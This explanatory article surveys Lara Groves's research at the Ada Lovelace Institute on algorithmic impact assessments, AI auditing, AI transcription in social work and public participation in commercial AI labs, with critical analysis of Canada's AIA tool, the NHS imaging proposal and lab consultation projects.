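# Lara Groves on algorithmic impact assessments, AI auditing and public participation

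## Lara Groves and the accountability tools she studies

Lara Groves is a senior researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London and Brussels that studies how data and AI affect people and society. Groves works on algorithmic accountability, or how to make the organisations that build and use AI answer to the people it affects. Groves and colleagues have studied three ways to do this: impact assessments, audits and public participation.

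Groves took an MSc in Democracy at University College London. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's staff profile, Groves then worked as a technology policy consultant and in research, public affairs and campaigns for think tanks, political parties and advocacy groups. Aspen Digital's *Lara Groves*, a profile from a US policy organisation, adds membership of a working group on AI and food security. Groves was still a senior researcher when the institute published its study of AI in social work in February 2026: Greenberg, in *AI Transcription Tools in Social Care*, quotes Groves under that title as a co-author. The main projects are:

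- February 2022: the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment*, a proposed assessment for developers who want access to NHS medical images. Groves led the research.
- June 2023: *Going Public*, a conference paper on public participation in commercial AI labs, with Aidan Peppin, Andrew Strait and Jenny Brennan. The institute's own report followed in December.
- 2024: *Auditing Work*, a study of New York City's bias audit law, with Jacob Metcalf, Alayna Kennedy, Briana Vecchione and Andrew Strait.
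- June 2024: *Code & conduct*, an institute report on how to create third-party auditing regimes for AI.
- February 2026: a study of AI transcription tools in social work, with institute colleagues. Parker (2026), in *Scribe and prejudice?*, introduced it to a government readership.

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds social research, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in 2018 and still funds it. The founding partners included the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. The institute's *Our funders* also lists the Arts and Humanities Research Council, the Health Foundation and Luminate, a philanthropic organisation.

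The Ada Lovelace Institute works with technology companies but takes no money from them or any other part of the private sector. Its *How we work with industry* allows staff to interview company employees and hold workshops with them, but not to do private consultancy or sign non-disclosure agreements. Participants can remain anonymous, though the institute always makes the results public. Several of Groves's studies rely on interviews with people inside the organisations concerned, so readers can see the findings but often cannot tell which company an interviewee worked for.

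The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Strategy 2025-28* (2025) identifies obstacles including a lack of tools and incentives for evaluating what AI does, and how little say affected people have over it. Groves's projects deal with both.

### Accountability as a relationship

The Ada Lovelace Institute's health study takes its definition of accountability from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct and the forum can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which "accountable" often means little more than "responsible" or "open".

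At a village sports club's annual meeting, for example, the treasurer presents the accounts and the members ask why the new roof cost twice the estimate. If the answer does not satisfy them, they can reject the accounts or elect someone else. Here the treasurer is the actor and the meeting is the forum.

If the club abolishes the meeting and posts its accounts online instead, members have the same figures as before, perhaps more. But the treasurer no longer has to answer the question about the roof, and the members can no longer remove the treasurer. Publication can help a forum do its work, and may prompt people to form one, but it cannot replace the meeting.

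### Two terms for four activities

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured assessment of an AI system's possible effects on people and society, begun before anyone uses the system. An algorithm audit tests an existing system, or the organisation running it, for a particular risk or against a particular standard. Public participation means involving the public in decisions about a system. It can happen at any stage, from the decision to build the system to a review of its results years later.

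These meanings were far from settled in 2020, when the institute and the charity DataKind UK reviewed the field. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* found that policymakers, computer scientists and social scientists were using two terms for four different activities:

| Term | Activity | When | Usually done by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm audit | Bias audit: a narrow test for bias | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | *Gender Shades*, a test of facial analysis software |
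| Algorithm audit | Regulatory inspection: a broad check against rules or norms | After deployment, sometimes continuing | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | The UK data protection regulator's draft auditing framework |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Risk assessment: a forecast of effects on society | Before deployment, sometimes continuing | The system's creators or commissioners | Canada's AIA |
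| Algorithmic impact assessment | Impact evaluation: a study of actual effects | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | A Stanford evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |

The confusion mattered in practice because a minister who promised an "audit" might have meant something like a financial audit, which covers a whole organisation, while a computer scientist would have heard a proposal to test one hypothesis. The bias audit developed from a type of field experiment in which researchers send employers identical job applications under different names and count the replies. When applied to software, the auditor varies the inputs and compares the outputs, usually without needing access to the code. This lets outsiders run the test, but it also limits what they can conclude. A system that treats men and women alike may still discriminate by age or disability,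 or may not work.

*Gender Shades* shows how much such a test can achieve without any formal forum. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru ran photographs of people with a wide range of skin types through commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, and found that it misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women most often. When Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji repeated the test about a year later, all three companies had released new versions, and error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini thought the original audit had helped by naming the companies and testing competitors side by side. Publicity can therefore change conduct, but these companies had reputations to protect and rivals to fear, and none of them was obliged to respond.

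Regulatory inspectors examine an organisation's documents, working practices and staff behaviour as well as code and outputs, so they need either the organisation's cooperation or legal powers. In 2020 regulators had no developed method for such inspections.

Audits also differ by who conducts them. In a first-party audit, an organisation's own staff test its system. In a second-party audit, a contractor or business partner does so on the organisation's behalf. A third-party auditor is independent of both the system's developer and the organisation using it. In-house staff and contractors tend to have more access to data and code than outsiders, but less freedom to criticise the company. Writers disagree about whether an auditor paid by the audited company counts as a third party. The question matters legally in New York City, where Local Law 144 requires annual independent bias audits of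 certain hiring software.

By 2022 the institute was using the term "AIA" more narrowly. Its health study defines an AIA in almost the same words that *Examining the Black Box* had used for risk assessment alone.

### From AI Now's proposal to Canada's questionnaire

Impact assessment is much older than AI. Planners who want to redesign a highway have to study how the change will affect people living nearby, and European data protection law has made privacy risk assessments routine. In 2017, the legal scholar Andrew Selbst proposed "algorithmic impact statements" for predictive policing. In 2018, the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, published a full framework for public agencies, in which the communities affected by an algorithm would take part.

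An assessor who works from a design has to predict harms, which is harder for software than for a highway. The Institute for the Future of Work's *International learnings on algorithmic impact assessments* is a transcript of a British parliamentary group's event where Brittany Smith, then policy director of the research institute Data & Society, described the problem. She said that the harms of algorithmic systems fall unevenly, and that they emerge only once the systems are part of society, or are often visible only in the aggregate. Most proposals therefore add monitoring or repeat assessments after launch.

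Canada was the first to put AIAs into regular use. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since April 2019, requires federal institutions to complete AIAs for systems that make or support administrative decisions about people. Groves's team knew of no other AIA in practice when they wrote in 2022. The Canadian questionnaire then had 60 questions, and departments had published four completed assessments.

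The questionnaire has since grown to 106 questions. In May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described 65 questions that measure risk, worth up to 169 points in total, and 41 on safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80 per cent of the safeguard points may deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage of the maximum, places the system in one of four levels, which determine how much peer review and human involvement the directive requires.

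If a department scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 per cent, its system is in Level III, "high impact". If the department also earns 62 safeguard points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, and the system moves down to Level II, "moderate impact".

Questions about consultation account for only 10 of the 77 safeguard points, so a department could score zero on them and still qualify for the reduction by earning the other 67. The guidance also tells staff who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score, so on risk questions an unknown risk can be scored as a low one.

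Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and they must publish the final version. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), amendments in 2023 extended the directive to services inside government and required departments to publish the AIA and the peer review findings before launch. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed risk-management framework for Canada, notes that systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply.

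At least nine assessments are now public. The Open Government Portal, the federal government's website for such records, has assessments for remote reporting at the border, visitor records, a recruitment pilot, the processing of privately sponsored refugees, proof of vaccination, and facial recognition in passport applications. Veterans Affairs Canada has posted two, for disability and mental health benefits. The ninth, for visa applications, has been the subject of its own study. The Open Government Partnership, an international body that promotes transparency, reports that the Treasury Board has been making the tool more flexible for low-impact systems to encourage compliance, which suggests that some departments have been slow to use it.

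### What publication achieved in Canada

Benoit Deshaies, then acting director for data and AI at the Treasury Board Secretariat, told the event at which Smith spoke that publishing the results "creates accountability". He also credited publication with better assessments, less misinformation and more opportunities for dialogue. His claim about accountability is too strong by Bovens's definition, though the Canadian scheme involves more than publication. The Secretariat oversees compliance, experts review some of the systems, and departments must offer people a way to challenge decisions. This last requirement lets an applicant contest a particular result but gives applicants as a group no power to question the system that helped produce it.

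Canada's immigration department uses an algorithm to sort temporary resident visa applications by risk, and it has published both its algorithmic impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared these documents with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The documents emphasized transparency and procedural safeguards. Applicants tried to work out how decisions were made by comparing their cases with those of strangers, and many of the hardships they described came from waiting, which the assessment did not adequately cover. People who post on Reddit are not a representative sample of applicants, and they cannot know which delays the algorithm caused. Still, the study is good evidence that publishing an assessment may not help the people affected understand or dispute a decision.

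Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, make a related criticism of the federal AI register, a public list that the Canadian government opened in November 2025. They analysed all 409 entries and found that 86 per cent of the systems served internal purposes. The entries described technical functions adequately but included little about staff discretion, training or uncertainty, and they warn of "visibility without contestability". They studied only the text of the register, so their findings cannot show how officials behave in practice. The gap between 409 systems and a handful of AIAs is also not a rate of non-compliance, since the directive covers only systems involved in administrative decisions.

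### Participation and Arnstein's ladder

Affected people can act as a forum only if they have some power over the decision. The usual scale for judging that power comes from town planning. Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on citizen involvement in its urban programmes, published "A Ladder of Citizen Participation" in 1969. It ranks eight forms of involvement by how much power they give citizens.

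The two lowest rungs of Arnstein's ladder are manipulation and therapy. Arnstein classed both as non-participation because officials use meetings to win support or correct people's attitudes. Arnstein called the next three rungs, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism. People receive information, give their opinions or get a few seats on a committee, but officials remain free to ignore them. On the top three rungs, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, citizens can negotiate on equal terms, hold a majority of the votes or run the programme themselves.

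A hospital choosing diagnostic software might do no more than put up a poster in the waiting room (informing), send patients a survey (consultation) or give two of them seats on a committee of twelve (placation). None of these would let patients block the purchase. If patients held half the votes, they could block it, and the hospital's managers would have to persuade them.

Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies. Neither citizens nor officials form a single bloc, and a real programme might need 150 rungs instead of eight. The ladder also measures only how much power participants have. Patients with a veto over the hospital's software might all come from groups it works well for, and might approve a system that fails everyone else.

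## Impact assessment in UK health and social care

In March 2021 the Ada Lovelace Institute agreed to work with NHSX, then a joint unit of NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care, to study how algorithmic impact assessments might work in the NHS. The institute's *Memorandum of understanding (MoU) for algorithmic impact assessment project* (2021) describes the research as independent. The department contributed a £66,000 grant, so the government helped to pay for advice on how the NHS should supervise developers.

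The NHS AI Lab, part of NHSX, wanted to gather chest X-rays, MRI scans and CT scans from across the country into one database, the National Medical Imaging Platform (NMIP). Companies and universities would apply to use the images for research, to train a new product or to test an existing one. A smaller database of chest images from the COVID-19 pandemic already had a Data Access Committee (DAC), which decided who could use it. Groves, Jenny Brennan, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Aidan Peppin and Andrew Strait proposed that the NMIP have a similar committee and that every application include an AIA.

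The team reviewed the literature, studied the Lab's documents and interviewed 20 people, including staff of the Lab and NHSX, clinicians, and developers who might apply for the data. The interviews changed the design. In an early version, applicants ran their own consultations with patients, but small firms had trouble recruiting anyone. "Why would they want to talk to us?" one interviewee asked. The researchers also saw a risk of participation washing, because a company that writes up its own consultation can play down the objections, so they had the Lab run the consultations.

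Developers of medical AI already had many rules to follow. The medicines regulator classifies medical software by risk, mainly to the individual patient. Data protection law requires a privacy assessment, but the organisation need not publish it. Research ethics committees examine a study's methods but not its wider effects on society. Groves's team designed the AIA to cover those effects and to let patients discuss them.

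### A chest X-ray tool in seven steps

Suppose a small company has software that sorts chest X-rays so that radiologists see the most urgent ones first. It wants to retrain the software on NMIP images before selling it to hospitals.

The first step is a "reflexive exercise", in which the company's staff examine their own assumptions. They meet for two to three hours to work through a template, and a notetaker spends another hour or two writing up the answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), a guide for applicants, divides the template into four parts:

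1. The team describes the software, its inputs and outputs, and the people it affects.
2. The team considers common ethical problems, such as privacy, discrimination and the loss of clinical skills.
3. The team imagines the best and worst cases. For the worst case, it considers both a failure and software that works exactly as intended.
4. The team lists possible harms, judges how important, urgent, difficult and detectable each one is, and suggests ways to reduce them.

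At best, a patient with a collapsed lung moves to the front of the queue. But moving one patient up delays others, and a hospital short of radiologists may not reach the end of the list until the next day. The software may also miss disease more often in some groups than in others. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites a 2021 study in which AI models for chest X-rays underdiagnosed patients from marginalised groups.

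Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the template produces no risk score. At this stage only the company can stop the project.

The second step is filtering. The company submits the template with its application, and an administrator checks that it is complete. DAC members with no conflict of interest then read it. They can reject the application if the answers are careless or full of jargon, or if they reveal a severe risk to patients or clinicians. The Lab suggested that it might have to hold workshops for only some projects if many teams applied. Groves's team recommended workshops for every project that passed the filter, at least at first, because otherwise the committee would have to guess which projects were riskiest before any patient had discussed them.

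For the third step, the Lab recruits and pays a panel of 25 to 30 patients and members of the public, and 8 to 12 of them meet for three hours to discuss the X-ray tool. The developers give a 20-minute presentation in plain English and answer questions. The panellists then spend 45 to 60 minutes working out who the tool could benefit or harm, while the developers stay silent unless the facilitator needs a fact from them. For example, a panellist might ask what happens to a person whose X-ray goes to the bottom of the list on a Friday night. An independent expert helps with technical points. The panellists vote on which harms matter most, but they cannot stop the project. A rapporteur from the Lab writes an account of the session for them to check.

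In the fourth step, synthesis, the company revises its template in light of the workshop and explains how it will reduce the harms. It might promise a maximum wait for every X-ray, whatever its ranking. The panellists then have two to four weeks to comment, and can give the DAC an advisory verdict on whether they find the software acceptable.

The DAC decides on access in the fifth step. Its draft terms of reference provide for at least 11 members: an independent chair and deputy chair, five academics from different fields, two patient representatives and two people from the Lab. It meets online every month and decides by majority vote after the project's principal investigator and a technical colleague present their case. The members compare the revised template with the rapporteur's account. For example, if the panel worried about the Friday-night patient and the company left this out of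 the template, the committee can demand more work or refuse access. If there is no majority, the chair refers the case to an appeals body.

The sixth step is publication. The committee must publish its decision within a month, and the Lab publishes the assessment with the name of someone at the company who will answer readers' questions, though readers cannot stop the company.

The proposal is inconsistent about publishing the assessments of applicants whom the DAC refuses after a workshop. In the main report, the researchers recommended publishing every assessment that had completed both the team exercise and the workshop, but under the user guide, only successful applicants have to publish. The public might then learn that the DAC had refused a company without learning what harms the panel had identified. Some interviewees had warned that publishing unsuccessful assessments could create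 legal liability.

In the seventh step, the company revises the assessment after two years, or sooner if the software or its use changes significantly. The DAC can make revision a condition of continued access and can withdraw access.

### Control of the data as a sanction

Groves's team noted that a voluntary AIA can fail because a company can list the ways its product might hurt people and launch it anyway. Researchers at Data & Society had argued that an assessment needs a source of legitimacy, such as a law that requires it. Britain had no such law, but the NHS controlled access to images that developers wanted. The DAC could therefore question developers and refuse them access, which made it a forum in Bovens's sense.

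The workshop also addresses a common weakness of AIAs. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* criticises conventional assessments for relying on self-reported checklists, which show compliance but not the experiences of the people affected. In the NHS design, the company still fills in its own template, but the workshop gives the committee a separate account to check it against.

The committee has the most power before it grants access. Once a company has trained its software, withdrawing the images prevents further work with them but does not erase what the software has learned, so the committee has little leverage over a company that has finished development. Even at the outset, a company it rejects can look for images elsewhere. The researchers acknowledged this when they wrote that the committee could stop a project from proceeding, "or at least, proceeding with NHS data".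 They also accepted that an AIA might identify harms without providing a way to remedy them. They left monitoring after launch to the medicines regulator, which already had a system for reporting incidents with medical devices. The NHS could extend its leverage by including later duties in the contract for the data.

The committee may also lack independence. It would sit inside the NHS, whose AI Lab existed to speed up AI adoption. Groves's team acknowledged that members might face political pressure, and that the committee had no statutory basis and would depend on NHS funding. Members used to judging privacy might also struggle to judge wider social harms.

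The researchers also worried that two patient representatives among 11 members might have little influence. On Arnstein's ladder, those two seats count as placation and the workshop counts as consultation. The researchers wrote that participants would ideally have direct power over design decisions and meet again before the system went into use, but they considered further rounds of involvement to be beyond the scope of the study.

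### Costs, transfer and the missing results

The Lab would organise the workshops and bear most of the cost. Groves's team estimated £3,000 for recruiting 30 panellists, £13,800 to £20,700 for their fees and £2,000 to £4,000 for administration. The total for a batch of five applications is £18,800 to £27,700, or roughly £3,800 to £5,500 each, excluding staff time and venues. The fee estimate may be too high, because it assumes all 30 panellists would attend all five workshops, while the plan needs only 8 to 12 at each.

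Central funding makes the process affordable for a small research group, but it also means the public pays for consultations that help companies improve their products. The researchers considered the expense necessary for building AI for high-stakes clinical use. They recognised that other organisations might lack the money or expertise, and that a national database could attract more applications than the Lab could easily handle.

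The researchers also warned that AIAs were not "ready to roll out" across all sectors. The template and exercises could be adapted for other fields, but the data access committee works only where somebody controls data that developers need. Without one, a company might have to assess itself, which the researchers accepted only as a short-term solution.

The NHS announced a pilot in February 2022, when the NMIP was still only a proposal. Computer Weekly quoted the pilot's backers as hoping to show the value of connecting developers with patients and health professionals much earlier. No completed NMIP assessment, evaluation of the pilot or record of the platform opening to applicants appears to be public.

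The evidence therefore covers the design of the process, not its results. The 20 interviews helped the researchers build an AIA that applicants could plausibly complete, but could not show whether it made developers consider more impacts, included affected people or reduced harm. The researchers had called for a trial to answer those questions.

### AI transcription in social work

Councils that buy AI tools can impose their own sanction by refusing to sign the contract. The institute's *Scribe and prejudice?*, which Oliver Bruff and Groves wrote with colleagues, examines how councils have introduced transcription software into social work. The software records and transcribes conversations, and it often drafts a summary or a document in the council's usual format.

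AI transcription tools appeal to an overstretched service because they could reduce paperwork. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*, the web page for the project, quotes Keir Starmer's claim, made when he was prime minister, that AI tools could "almost halve the time social workers spend on paperwork". According to CARE (2026), a Christian policy charity, the institute found that 85 local authorities were using transcription tools in social care.

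The researchers conducted 39 interviews with social workers and managers at 17 councils in England and Scotland. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, says the interviews took place between spring and autumn 2025. Almost all the social workers reported meaningful benefits, though some gained more than others. Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* lists time saved on administration, better relationships with the people they support and a better work-life balance. Social workers who don't have to take notes can pay more attention to the person speaking, so hours alone may understate the benefit. These are users' own impressions, not measurements of time saved.

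The tools can also add things that nobody said. CARE's account of the research mentions false warnings of suicidal thoughts in official records. The interviews cannot show how often this happens, but one such error could do serious damage. For example, if a father tells a social worker that the housing office "will be the death of me", the draft summary might state that he has considered suicide. If the social worker misses the error, it could influence a decision about his children months later.

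*AI transcription in social work records*, a commentary by the law firm Browne Jacobson, reports that social workers assumed full responsibility for the tools. They disagreed about how accurate the tools were and how much oversight they needed, and many lacked training and guidance. Checking a draft takes time, so the social worker who checks least may appear to save the most. If a father complains about a false entry, that social worker will have to explain it, even though they may have had no say in how the supplier built the software or in the council's decision to use it.

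Councils could look for such errors when they evaluate the tools, but the institute found that they focused on efficiency rather than the effects on people receiving care. A council that measured only the hours saved would treat the father's visit as a success. To find the error, it would have to compare a sample of drafts with the recordings, or ask people whether their records were right.

Groves made the same distinction in a statement in Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*, saying that a tool that saves time does not necessarily benefit the public, particularly where inaccuracy or a lack of accountability comes with it. Groves did not oppose the technology, and said policymakers should look at how it could help public sector workers.

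The institute wanted the UK government to require transparency reporting and broaden its pilots. Eichler (2026) reports that it also proposed a What Works Centre for AI in public services to gather evidence on the technology's effects. It wanted councils to specify the outcomes and impact they expect when they buy a tool. This recommendation is the closest to the NHS proposal, because a council can hold a supplier to written expectations. According to Social Work Today, the institute also called for communities and civil society to help assess wider effects, but the council would still decide whether to buy.

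Errors have since been found elsewhere. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, had found drugs and diagnoses wrongly transcribed. The NHS was using 27 such tools, none of them regulated as medical devices. In September 2026, *Family justice "at risk from AI transcription tools"* (Hilborne, 2026) reported a warning that social workers' use of the software threatened the integrity of documents in family cases.

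Much less is known about what people receiving care think of the tools. Bruff and Groves's team interviewed staff, and *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) describes public views as heavily underexplored. The government continues to encourage adoption. The Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026) announced guidance in November to help more care services use digital tools.

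## Public participation in commercial AI labs

In *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) asked people in and around commercial AI labs which methods they used to involve the public and what obstacles they faced. A lab that consults the public can pick the participants, set the questions and decide what to do with the answers. In the NHS proposal, by contrast, a public body would recruit the patients, run the workshop and decide which developers got the data.

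The team held 12 video interviews, each an hour long, between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine interviewees worked at AI companies, ranging from start-ups to large firms. The other three were outside experts, one at a technology non-profit and two at universities. The team had difficulty recruiting participants, despite sending 47 direct invitations and posting on two Slack boards for people working in responsible technology. Twelve people refused outright, and at least 23 other invitees never gave an interview.

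Groves then coded the transcripts, which means labelling passages by subject. The team cut the first 71 codes to 56 by dropping some that were too broad and merging others, such as "building rapport" and "relationship building", and grouped the rest into six themes. Four covered influences on whether a company adopts participation: its internal workings, its commercial interests, conditions across the industry, and social and moral concerns. The other two covered the purposes of participation and its methods.

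Interviewees generally approved of participation. One called it an obligation for any company whose technology might solve people's problems, and another said it should lead to better products and higher profits. Practitioners trying to deal with bias and unfairness often had to present the work to colleagues as a way to raise revenue.

### Obstacles inside the companies

Participation takes time and money before it produces anything a company can measure. "You actually have to invest before you need something from people," said one interviewee at a large company. Another wanted to do more participatory work but thought other research, such as making language models truthful, would come first. Many said practitioners lacked the skills for it, because few had a background in social science or had worked with community groups.

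Interviewees often said it was also unclear who in their company should lead participation work. Projects tended to start when a team ran into a particular design problem. One interviewee said that companies did not recognise or reward the staff who ran these projects. Overworked employees had little time to find colleagues who had tried something similar.

Many interviewees worried about exploiting participants, and two used the term "participation washing", which means presenting token or extractive public involvement as if it gave people real influence. Mona Sloane and colleagues, whose work the paper draws on, distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice. A company that has people label its training data and then advertises their "participation" is describing participation as work as if it were participation as justice.

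One interviewee at a large company recalled an instruction, on an adequately funded project, to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. The same person said a firm could talk to a few Black people, hear that a product was fine and congratulate itself on being fair. Most of the paper's sharpest quotations come from this interviewee. They are good evidence that such pressure exists, but they don't show how common it is.

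Companies had little reason to be open about what they did. One interviewee thought that publishing a method's details could give away intellectual property, and others worried about their company's reputation. Bad publicity did not seem to pressure companies to be more open. The interviewee who had described the instruction said that five years of critical headlines had not affected share price or revenue.

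### Reported methods on Arnstein's ladder

When the researchers asked about methods, interviewees mostly listed ones they had heard of. The most common was consulting people outside the company, generally experts rather than members of the public, about a product's design or usability.

Groves and colleagues placed participation methods on Arnstein's ladder, a scale of citizen power from town planning. They classed surveys and requests for comment as non-participation; user testing, crowdsourcing, co-design, workshops and open-source software as tokenism; and citizens' juries, cooperatives, participatory design, audits and impact assessments as citizen power.

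Some of these placements are hard to defend. Arnstein's own article lists attitude surveys as a form of consultation, which belongs under tokenism. Co-design and participatory design overlap heavily, yet they are in different bands. A company can also carry out an audit or an impact assessment without speaking to any member of the public. Canadian departments complete their impact assessments by questionnaire. Even the NHS assessment, which included a patient workshop, gave patients only two committee seats from which to vote on whether a project went ahead.

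A method's name therefore does not determine how much power it gives participants. Suppose a lab asks a citizens' jury whether its chatbot should give medical advice. Twenty people hear from doctors over four weekends and write a report, which the company is free to ignore. If the company instead sent its users a one-question survey and bound itself in advance to follow the result, those users would have more power than the jury, though probably less understanding of the question. Placing either method on the ladder requires knowing who set the question and what the company was obliged to do with the answer.

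### From few reported projects to little participation

The researchers concluded that labs probably made little use of participatory methods, since interviewees could describe few projects. They acknowledged that interviewees might not know about some projects or might not feel free to discuss them. But most had joined the study because they already knew about participation in AI, so the researchers thought they would probably have described more projects if more existed.

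The argument is reasonable, since a sample of enthusiasts should make participation look more common than it is. But it fits poorly with the finding that responsibility was scattered. In a company of thousands, an employee interested in participation may know nothing about a project in another division, and the researchers would have liked to interview several people at each of the largest firms. Confidentiality could also hide some participation. Three of the 12 interviewees refused to let the team quote them, even anonymously, and people with more to disclose may have been more likely to decline the interview.

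The sample also left out some major labs and everyone outside North America and Europe. The team did not interview members of the public who had taken part in a company's project, so the study cannot show what participants thought of the projects. The interviews support the claim that participation was not routine in these companies and explain why, but they cannot show how many projects there were.

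Groves and colleagues called for researchers to observe live projects inside labs to fill some of these gaps. They urged executives to connect interested teams across firms, pay for research whose lessons would be public, and challenge the assumption that participation conflicts with the business model. Like many interviewees, they also asked governments for regulation and funding. Two interviewees pointed to the US process for approving medical devices, which they said requires patient involvement. Another warned that companies would look for ways around any rule.

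### Why general-purpose models are harder to consult on

The developers of a chest X-ray tool know roughly who will use it and whom it will affect. Patients can therefore raise specific problems, and the developers can respond to them.

Suppose a lab asks the same patients about a language model. One customer will use it to draft social work records, another to screen job applicants, and many people will ask it about their health. The lab cannot easily decide whom to invite, because the model might affect almost anyone. Without a specific use to discuss, the participants may resort to principles such as "be fair", which they can all accept while disagreeing about individual cases. If they identify a problem in hiring, the lab may be unable to fix it, because the employer decides how to use the model's output.

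Five interviewees raised some version of this difficulty. One recalled a public discussion of AI models in general that lacked focus and, in the company's view, had no useful impact. An interviewee who had worked with product teams said those teams got much clearer feedback because their goals were specific. Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Inclusive AI* similarly warns that the scale of these technologies makes it hard for developers to anticipate every use.

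Despite this difficulty, there is still a case for consulting people. One interviewee thought the public should have a say because someone who posted a picture in 2007 could not have known that a company would train a model on it over a decade later. A lab can make the discussion more concrete by showing participants specific examples, though someone has to choose them.

### What labs have done since

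Labs have become more willing to consult the public and publish the results. Groves noted in *Going public*, the institute's longer report of December 2023, that some companies had hired staff specifically to run participation projects. In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, ran an exercise on AI risks with OpenAI as a "committed audience". Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes how participants chose between pairs of statements about AI safety and could add their own.

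OpenAI also funded ten teams, out of nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reported that public opinion could change from day to day, and that some teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI. The company promised a system for building public input into its models.

Three later projects show more clearly what participants could influence. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a model for Anthropic on principles from the American public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared people's preferences with the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released the criteria that participants in the OpenAI study had written.

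| Project | Participants | Who chose the questions | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 1,002 US adults | Researchers wrote 21 opening statements; participants added more | A separate test model |
| OpenAI, *Collective alignment* | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | OpenAI selected the prompts and responses | Some wording in the Model Spec |
| Hitzig and colleagues | The same group, then 982 people in a follow-up | OpenAI supplied the prompts and some criteria; participants could add criteria | A public dataset for examining models |

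The Anthropic project gave participants the most freedom to set the agenda. They voted on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and offensive material, which left 275 statements. They also removed requests that could not be met by changing the AI's principles, such as asking it to report illegal activity.

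To choose among the rest, the researchers used voting patterns to sort participants into two opinion groups. They then multiplied the estimated share of each group that agreed with a statement:

score = share agreeing in group A × share agreeing in group B

A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other would score 0.72, just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. One supported by 95 per cent of one group but only half of the other would score 0.475. *Alignment as Jurisprudence (2026)* warns that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule. The formula partly addresses this, because a larger group cannot outvote the other on its own, but it does not protect a small minority scattered across both groups.

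The researchers chose the cut-off to keep 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, the written principles it used to train its Claude models. They trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it showed less bias than the other in all nine social categories tested and did about equally well on language and maths. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

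These results show that public input can change a model's behaviour, but not that the model followed the public's wishes in general. The researchers had no direct measure of that, and *C3AI (2025)* noted that nobody had yet investigated how far such a model follows a specific principle. Participants did not discuss the statements with each other, and the researchers had screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI. Anthropic later reported in the model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle from this research to encourage respect for disability rights.

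OpenAI's 2025 study asked participants about concrete cases instead of general principles. Each participant reviewed between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each and explained the ranking. A separate AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 per cent of the time. The figure does not mean that 80 per cent approved of the Model Spec, since participants had not reviewed the document. It also depends on which prompts OpenAI selected and how its model interpreted the rules.

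Where people disagreed with the document, staff and AI models drafted changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) records a revision to the rule on political content. According to LLMBase, the company rejected a proposal to allow tailored political content and deferred one on erotica for consenting adults. There may be good reasons to overrule a survey, such as the risk of mass political manipulation, which people ranking individual responses had no reason to consider. But OpenAI did not ask participants whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant.

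The follow-up made the participants' reasoning easier to inspect. Hitzig and colleagues released around 15,000 criteria covering 986 prompts. They found that scores based on these criteria correctly predicted a person's preference between two responses just over 60 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. They stressed that the criteria represented participants' views, not OpenAI's. Outsiders can use the data to criticise the company's models, but it does not oblige the company to change them.

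The labs have kept final authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec and that staff from across the company approve the final version, with public feedback as one of several influences. It adds that the company's models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, so changing its wording may not immediately change what users see.

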